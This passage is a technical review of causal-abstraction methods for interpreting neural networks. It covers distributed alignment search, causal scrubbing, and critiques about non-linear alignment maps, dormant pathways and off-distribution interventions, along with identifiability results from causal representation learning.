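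The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $h_1$ should give "true", but the sum is only about 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every swap succeeds. The network contains both variables, each along a direction that involves both neurons.

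Polysemantic neurons suggest that this is common in large networks, but the results of Arora and colleagues suggest that single neurons are sometimes good enough.

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Earlier researchers had to propose groups of neurons and test them one at a time, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong groups could miss real structure. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in March 2023, learns the rotation by gradient descent instead.

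Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at one location for the base and the source, and let $R$ be a rotation matrix. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates of a vector and sets the others to zero. DAS replaces $h_b$ with

$$h^* = R^\top\left[(I - P)Rh_b + PRh_s\right].$$

In words, it rotates both activations, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the remainder from the base, and rotates the result back. The objective is to find the rotation for which the network's outputs after such swaps best match the simple model's:

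$$\min_R \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\left(\mathcal{L}_{h_b \leftarrow h^*}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\right),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a base and a source input.
2. Compute the simple model's output after the swap, which serves as the correct answer.
3. Run the network with $h^*$ in place of $h_b$.
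4. Adjust $R$ to reduce the cross-entropy, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

The result is a $k$-dimensional subspace proposed as the variable's location, together with the subspace's IIA. Researchers still have to choose the layer and $k$. The restriction to rotations is important because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make swaps succeed in a network that doesn't use the variable. *Model Alignment Search* extends the idea to pairs of networks. It learns transformations that transfer a variable, such as the number of items in a counting task, from one network to another trained from different random initial weights.

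### Hierarchical equality and word meanings

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and is trained to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious procedure is to work out whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. The network made no errors, and the researchers used DAS to test whether it followed this procedure.

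In the first of the network's three layers, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate results with an IIA of 1.00, compared with about 0.50 by chance. The closest alignment to individual neurons reached 0.73, and a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60. The brute-force figure may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same nine brute-force scores for this network and for a language model, which looks like a copying error. A rival hypothesis, that the layer passes on the identity of the first object, scored no better than chance.

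These scores are impressive, but they are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs that DAS was trained on, so they don't show that the alignment works on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The result for large networks seems to me a reason for caution as well as reassurance, because DAS raised IIA above chance in networks that had learned nothing.

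 With enough spare dimensions, DAS can partly control the output of a network that never learned the task.

Their second experiment used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", for instance. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace and found a separate part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation between them. In the equality network, the same search gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network's subspace held the result of the comparison but not the objects. A perfect IIA shows that swapping a subspace has the same effect as swapping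 the variable, but the subspace may contain more information than the variable.

### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. Their version of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. It starts with a gradual boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates and sharpens it during training.

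Wu and colleagues compared four simple models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
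| The two limits as a single unit | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

An IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap occasionally corrects a mistake. The results clearly favour the two boundary models, especially given their lower baselines, and Wu and colleagues report that the alignment held when they varied the inputs and instructions. They conclude that Alpaca uses two true-or-false variables. However, the scores don't distinguish this two-variable model from the single-boundary model, which describes the same procedure more coarsely, and they can't rule out untested procedures.

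### Different models for different inputs

Most scores fall well short of 100%, and an IIA of 70% is hard to interpret. The simple model might be right for most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, examined this problem in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

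At each layer, they used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the three possible sums of two numbers, and the full sum. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But none of the partial sums fitted every swap, so the claim that this network computes $S = a + b$ first is only partly true.

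The causal model that uses the full sum as its variable scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial. It specifies no intermediate steps, and a subspace that contains all the relevant information will pass the test whether or not the network has done the addition.

Their solution is to assign different inputs to different simple models. A combined model might use $a + b$ when $a$ is small, $b + c$ when $a$ is larger, and the trivial model for all other inputs. They measure the combined model's faithfulness by IIA and its strength by the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. To assign inputs, an algorithm ranks them by how well their swaps succeed under each model and adds them to a group while the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.

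On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, two of the combinations covered 75% and 88% of inputs at 100% faithfulness, while the single models covered about half or less. At a threshold of 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage. Some improvement at high thresholds is unsurprising, because the algorithm uses the swap results to assign inputs to models. A rule that predicted which model would fit a new input would be much stronger evidence that GPT-2 switches between procedures.

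### Ablation, sufficiency and necessity

A successful swap shows that changing one location is sufficient to change the output as predicted, but not that the network needs that location to work. Suppose an adder stores $S$ in both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $h_1 + c$ unless $h_1$ is zero, in which case it outputs $h_2 + c$. With inputs from 1 to 10, $S$ is never zero, so every swap of $h_1$ works and the IIA is 100%. But setting $h_1$ to zero doesn't change the output, because the adder then uses $h_2$.

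Ablation is the usual test of necessity. Researchers replace a component's normal value and check whether the behaviour persists. The result can depend on the replacement value. In the adder with a backup, setting $h_1$ to zero suggests it is unnecessary, but setting it to its average value of 11 gives the answer $11 + c$, which is usually wrong.

A component can also be necessary without carrying a variable. If an adder multiplied its answer by a neuron that is always 1, setting that neuron to zero would make every answer zero. An interchange intervention on the neuron would change nothing, because every source input gives it the same value. Geiger and colleagues (2025) similarly note that steering can control a model through activations that never vary, and so reveal little about how the model reasons. They describe ablation as a test of whether a model uses a concept, which leaves open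 how the model uses it.

Researchers can test whether a whole circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022, develops a stricter version of this test. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations can be replaced without affecting its behaviour. For example, if only $S$ matters at some location in the adder, then replacing the activation there for (1, 2, 3) with the one for (2, 1, 7) should leave the output at 6, because $S = 3$ in both cases.

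The full procedure works backwards from the output and replaces the value on every connection. Connections inside the proposed circuit receive values from random inputs with the same value for the relevant variable, and all others receive values from any random input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient and that the details left out of the hypothesis don't matter. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, scrubbing uses the simple model only to select replacement inputs. It never changes a variable in that model, so it doesn't test a prediction like the 12 in the adder example and can't show that the circuit is necessary.

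### Training a network to have the variable

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, uses nearly the same objective as DAS. It fixes the variable's location and changes the network's weights until swaps there have the predicted effect, whereas DAS keeps the network fixed and learns the location. In the first AND network above, a single training update raised the weight of $x_1$ in $h_1$ from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of $x_2$ in $h_2$ from 0.50 to about 0.55, with small adjustments to the output. The IIA rose from 81.25% to 100%.

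If the training loss reaches zero over all pairs, the simple model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues (2022) tried the method on three tasks, including a picture puzzle in which one handwritten digit indicates which of three others to read. On all three, the method generalised better to new kinds of input and achieved higher IIA than either data augmentation or training the network to predict the variable as an extra task.

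This shows that a network can solve a task using a chosen variable, but it is weak evidence about how ordinarily trained networks solve it. It also doesn't show that the variable is necessary, because the adder with a backup would already have a perfect score. The main advantage is that researchers know where the variable is, which also makes such networks useful as benchmarks for other methods. *CAuSE* (2025) uses this kind of loss to tie written explanations to the image-and-text classifiers they describe, by penalising differences between the outputs of two models after matching swaps. However, Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training loss designed for interpretability.

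## Successful swaps that do not reveal the network's own variables

An interchange intervention can produce exactly the output that a simple model predicts, even at a location where the network doesn't normally compute the model's variable. The risk is greatest when researchers use a search to choose which part of an activation to swap, as in DAS, because the search selects for the right output regardless of how the swap produces it. Several groups have explained how this can happen, but they disagree about how much it matters.

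### Alignment maps without restrictions

DAS rotates an activation before swapping some of its coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that such maps can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

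1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

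These are fairly mild. The second, for instance, holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. The adder from the previous section illustrates the idea. Suppose a network computes $a + b$ first, and we want to "show" that it starts with $b + c$. Every input has its own activation, so the map can rewrite that activation as a pair containing the value of $b + c$ and a label that identifies the input. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (5, "1,2,3"), and the source (5, 4, 8) becomes (12, "5,4,8"). Swapping the first entry gives (12, "1,2,3"), a pair that no input produces. The inverse map must turn this pair into some activation, and we can choose one that makes the later layers output 13, the answer the hypothesis predicts (1 + 12).

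If we do the same for every mixed pair, the IIA for $b + c$ is 100%. The same method works for $a + c$. The map does the addition, and the network only supplies a record of the input and a way to produce each answer.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't mean that training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first used the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger and colleagues had first tried DAS. With a rotation, the IIA for the two intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the network's third layer. With the more flexible map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights.

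The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the milk to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". The simple model had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. They don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so in this respect the experiment goes further than the theorem.

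The simplest map that reaches a high IIA is more informative. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later. A linear map came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

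The flexible maps worked on held-out sentences, but their IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. In the equality task, IIA for the hypothesis that a layer passes on the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the trained map wasn't powerful enough. The "any algorithm" claim therefore applies better to maps of unlimited power than to the maps researchers can train.

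### Whether linear maps are a principled restriction

Sutter and colleagues call the problem raised by this theorem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, a successful swap is no evidence that the network uses the proposed variables. They have not agreed on how complex a map can be between these extremes. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier and did not settle it.

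One reasonable argument for simple maps is that a transformer's layers read the residual stream through matrices, so the next layer can pick out a linear subspace directly. If only an eight-layer map can find a variable, the network would probably need several more layers to use it. But this argument doesn't justify considering only linear maps, because most locations in a network have more non-linear layers after them.

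Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of the Pythia results, but say they can't formally justify this intuition. They also found that linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps, too, can learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise studying the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

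Linearity is therefore better seen as a useful limit on the map's power than as a principle. Two further checks that don't depend on it are to test the map on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, such as new names, and to train the same type of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the map succeeds on the random copy too, a high IIA is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

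### Dormant pathways

Swaps along a single direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap may change the output by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. This can happen when the direction combines two others. A *disconnected* direction has different values for the two inputs, but the later layers do not use it. A *dormant* direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value for both inputs. Swapping either one alone has no effect on the output.

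Their toy network has three hidden neurons and copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Consider a swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. For a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the result is

$$h^* = h_b + \left(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\right)v.$$

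With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The term in brackets is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had swapped $h_3$. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ but changes the output through $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the indirect object. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but didn't seem to contribute. It has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix reduces their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what follows.

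They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream, and compared swapping the state along each direction with swapping the whole state at the same place. The table gives the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A fall of 100% would mean that the model has, on average, no preference between the two names.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
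|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept an effect of 127.5% after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful to the model's computation. They also connect dormant pathways to fact editing in language models. A small weight change can alter a stored fact by opening such a pathway, which may explain why edits sometimes work in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored.

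### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied within a few months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first object to the test itself. Removing the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction in the toy network leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20% of the effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that was supposed to be genuine.

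This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length one gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make their point stronger, but this result weakens it. The test still can't tell the two directions apart in this toy network, because the supposedly illusory direction has the same remainder apart from its length and so also keeps its full effect after rescaling.

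Makelov and colleagues had similarly conceded in a footnote that rotating the three hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, with the other two becoming a disconnected and dormant pair. They add that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, two separate parts of the model.

A second objection concerns the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, given that the model solves over 90% of the examples. They point out that the preference for the correct name can fall sharply without changing the answer. If the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring the fall in preference because several components often contribute to one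 answer, so three with an effect of this size would together change it. Both points are fair, and reporting both measures is better than choosing between them.

The reply is a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall, in which DAS learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer for that pair, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

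The two groups still disagree about what a successful swap establishes. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This is reasonable if the question is what someone could make the network do. But the −8% from swapping the whole activation of the MLP in layer 8 is strong evidence that this MLP doesn't normally pass on the position of the name, and this evidence doesn't rely on the disputed test. The two groups' measurements agree on this point. When Wu and colleagues traced the variable through layer 8, the IIA rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the layer's output, but it stayed at about 4% in the MLP's hidden activations.

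### Activations outside the natural range

By definition, a dormant direction affects the output only when it takes a value it doesn't have on ordinary inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general problem of interventions that create activations the network doesn't normally produce. Copying an entire activation from another run gives a value that the network does produce, but copying only part of it can create a combination that never occurs.

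Swapping coordinates between two natural activations can produce a point outside the region where natural activations lie. Suppose all the natural activations of some class lie within a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped.

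Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with activations altered by three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ and the departure $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, replacing 3 with 0.5 does not change the network's output, even if no input produces the resulting combination of values.

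Other departures give the expected answer by an unexpected route. Grant and colleagues constructed a network that assigns an activation to class A if at least one of three units is positive:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. On these activations, class A activates $u_1$ or $u_2$, class B activates nothing, and $u_3$ is always zero.

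The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to both class B activations changes both decisions to A. In the first case, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the only positive unit is $u_3$, which no natural input activates. In the second case, the decision changes through $u_1$, which class A uses. A researcher who recorded only the decisions would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A.

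The same departure may have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, $u_3$ also feeds a third class, C. The altered activation still gives class A when a separate context signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal is 0.9, although no natural activation would give C at that level. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

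They also tried to reduce the problem during training. For each swap, the simple model specifies the values that the variables should have afterwards. The researchers average natural activations with those values to obtain a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, and penalise the distance between this target and the altered activation $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}.$$

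Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$ is the usual objective and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the price-limit experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the variables' subspaces worked without the usual objective. It reduced the gap between natural and altered activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes left out of training.

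This result is encouraging, but an average of natural activations isn't necessarily natural itself. In the three-unit network above, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then zero, so the network doesn't assign this average to class A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty also applies to harmless departures and that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, partly because whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

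### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' results, the learned residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the excess can have a much simpler cause, though researchers have often read such results as a sign that the method has isolated a variable especially cleanly.

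Let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at some location, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations there. To first order (that is, treating the later layers as linear), copying the whole state changes the output by $w^\top\Delta$. With $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $\Delta = (2, 2)$,

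$$w^\top \Delta = 1 \times 2 + (-0.5) \times 2 = 2 - 1 = 1.$$

Swapping only the first coordinate changes the output by +2, twice as much as swapping everything, because the second coordinate would have contributed −1. Contributions add in this way for any division into perpendicular parts. Swapping one part therefore moves the output further in a given direction than swapping everything exactly when the other parts together would move it back, whether or not that part matches a variable the network uses.

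DAS isn't limited to the original coordinates. A swap along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect $(w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$, and the largest possible value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{10}\right) \approx 2.08.$$

The direction that achieves this lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. A swap along $\Delta$ has an effect of exactly 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps falling as the probability of the expected answer rises, so training tends to move towards the maximum. If $w$ and $\Delta$ were perpendicular, swapping the whole state would have no effect but a swap along the halfway direction still would, which is the pattern of a dormant pathway.

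Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the last activation before the output. The input affects the output only through this activation, so copying the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the DAS effect to the whole-state effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 for each model.

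They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same starting directions to match the effect of replacing the input, with a penalty on the squared error. The median result was within 3.0% of that effect. A close match is expected when the objective rewards it, but this means the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the objective researchers choose, so a large effect is weak evidence about the network.

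The tests gave little support to two other explanations. Using new pairs of inputs did not generally remove the excess, although the excess often disappeared when the new pairs used a different construction or template. In tasks on singular and plural subjects, the original pairs also changed the noun, which might have pushed the output back. With pairs that changed only grammatical number, the median ratios were still 1.20 to 2.14.

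Inside the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though Tanyel and Ayvaz found no significant positive effect from swapping the whole state, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

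Much of the excess effect came from attention. In one film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the entire layer-10 state at the verb "cherished" had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping along the learned direction had 86%. The learned-direction swap increased the last word's attention to the verb, and holding attention fixed reduced the swap's effect to 9%.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

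Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-state patching as a reference because it involves no training and therefore can't create an effect by searching for one. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
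3. If the whole state has no positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

In each case, they also suggest repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five extra runs per pair of inputs.

In some published results, swapping part of a state scores higher than swapping the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% where the whole state scores exactly 100%. A repeat of their experiment gave 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so that direction may not exceed the whole state. IIA can miss an excess because it measures only whether the answer is right, so two swaps that succeed on every pair get the same score however much their effects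 differ.

Copying the whole state works best as a reference when the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest and the expected answer is the source input's answer. In the adder, however, copying the whole state from (5, 4, 8) into a run on (1, 2, 3) at a late layer gives 17, while swapping only $S = a + b$ should give 12. Here the test is meant to find a learned subspace whose swap gives 12, a result that copying the whole state can't produce.

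A similar problem arises if the network really uses the two coordinates in the numerical example as separate variables. The first variable then has an effect of +2, but swapping the whole state has a smaller effect because it also changes the second variable. A larger effect from swapping a variable than from swapping the whole state is therefore a reason to look for other evidence about the variable, but it doesn't prove that the variable is spurious.

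### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a learned map, the usual tests may accept several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their first example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Algorithms with different intermediate variables can compute XOR. One might find that at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are. Another might check separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is.

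In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. In the other search, they started from just two candidate algorithms and tested which groups of neurons could stand for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

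As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits may overlap heavily. XOR is also an easy test because, apart from added noise, it has only four inputs. That gives 16 pairs of base and source, which leaves few chances to rule out a wrong hypothesis. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at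 least up to four gates. Language models perform far more tasks, but they are also far larger, and nobody can enumerate their circuits to find out which difference has the stronger effect.

Whether explanations need to be unique is debatable. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. A researcher who wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any variable that passes the relevant tests. By the working definition given earlier, several rival variables could all be interventionally meaningful for the same behaviour, but a perfect IIA doesn't justify calling one of them *the* variable that the network uses.

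Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is correct either, since another candidate may have just one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues think stricter causal criteria would help, such as requiring a justification for every component an explanation leaves out. They also suspect that a unique explanation may be impossible to find without strong assumptions about the network, and compare the problem to causal representation learning, where the same question arises about the hidden causes of data.

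## When hidden causes can be recovered from data

Without further assumptions, researchers in causal representation learning can't recover latent variables from the data they produced. More data doesn't help, because infinitely many other sets of variables would have produced the same data. Interventions on the latent variables can rule out most of these alternatives, and several recent theorems specify which interventions are enough.

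Let $Z = (Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ be the latent variables and $X = g(Z)$ the data, where $g$ is the mixing function. If the data are photographs of two balls, for example, $Z$ might contain the balls' positions. The theorems require that different values of $Z$ always give different data. If two arrangements of the balls gave the same photograph, no method could tell them apart. A learning method typically fits an encoder $f$, which turns the data into estimated latents $\hat{Z} = f(X)$, and a decoder $h$, which turns the estimates back into data.

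### Remixed variables that fit equally well

A perfect reconstruction of the data doesn't determine the latents, just as a network's activations don't determine its features. As Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, point out, we can apply any invertible function $b$ after the encoder and undo it before the decoder:

$$(h \circ b^{-1})\big((b \circ f)(x)\big) = h(f(x)).$$

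The new encoder and decoder reconstruct the data exactly as well as the old ones, but their latents are a remix of the originals.

Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat{Z}_1 = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{Z}_2 = \frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the decoder rotates them back before applying $g$, it produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. But if $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the positions of two balls, $\hat{Z}_1$ is proportional to their sum, so it isn't interventionally meaningful, just as the sum of an oven's settings isn't.

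Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that it disappears if the mixing is linear and the latents are independent but not normally distributed. For example, if $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square. The rotation turns the square into a diamond, in which $\hat{Z}_2$ must be 0 whenever $\hat{Z}_1$ is at its maximum. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, so independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent variables, will reject them.

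When the mixing is non-linear, independence is not enough to recover the hidden causes. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, with a fuller account in 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises the key step, which is that for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. For instance, if $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and $x_1$, then $x_2/x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$. A method that relies on independence alone could therefore accept the brightness of a single pixel as one of the hidden causes.

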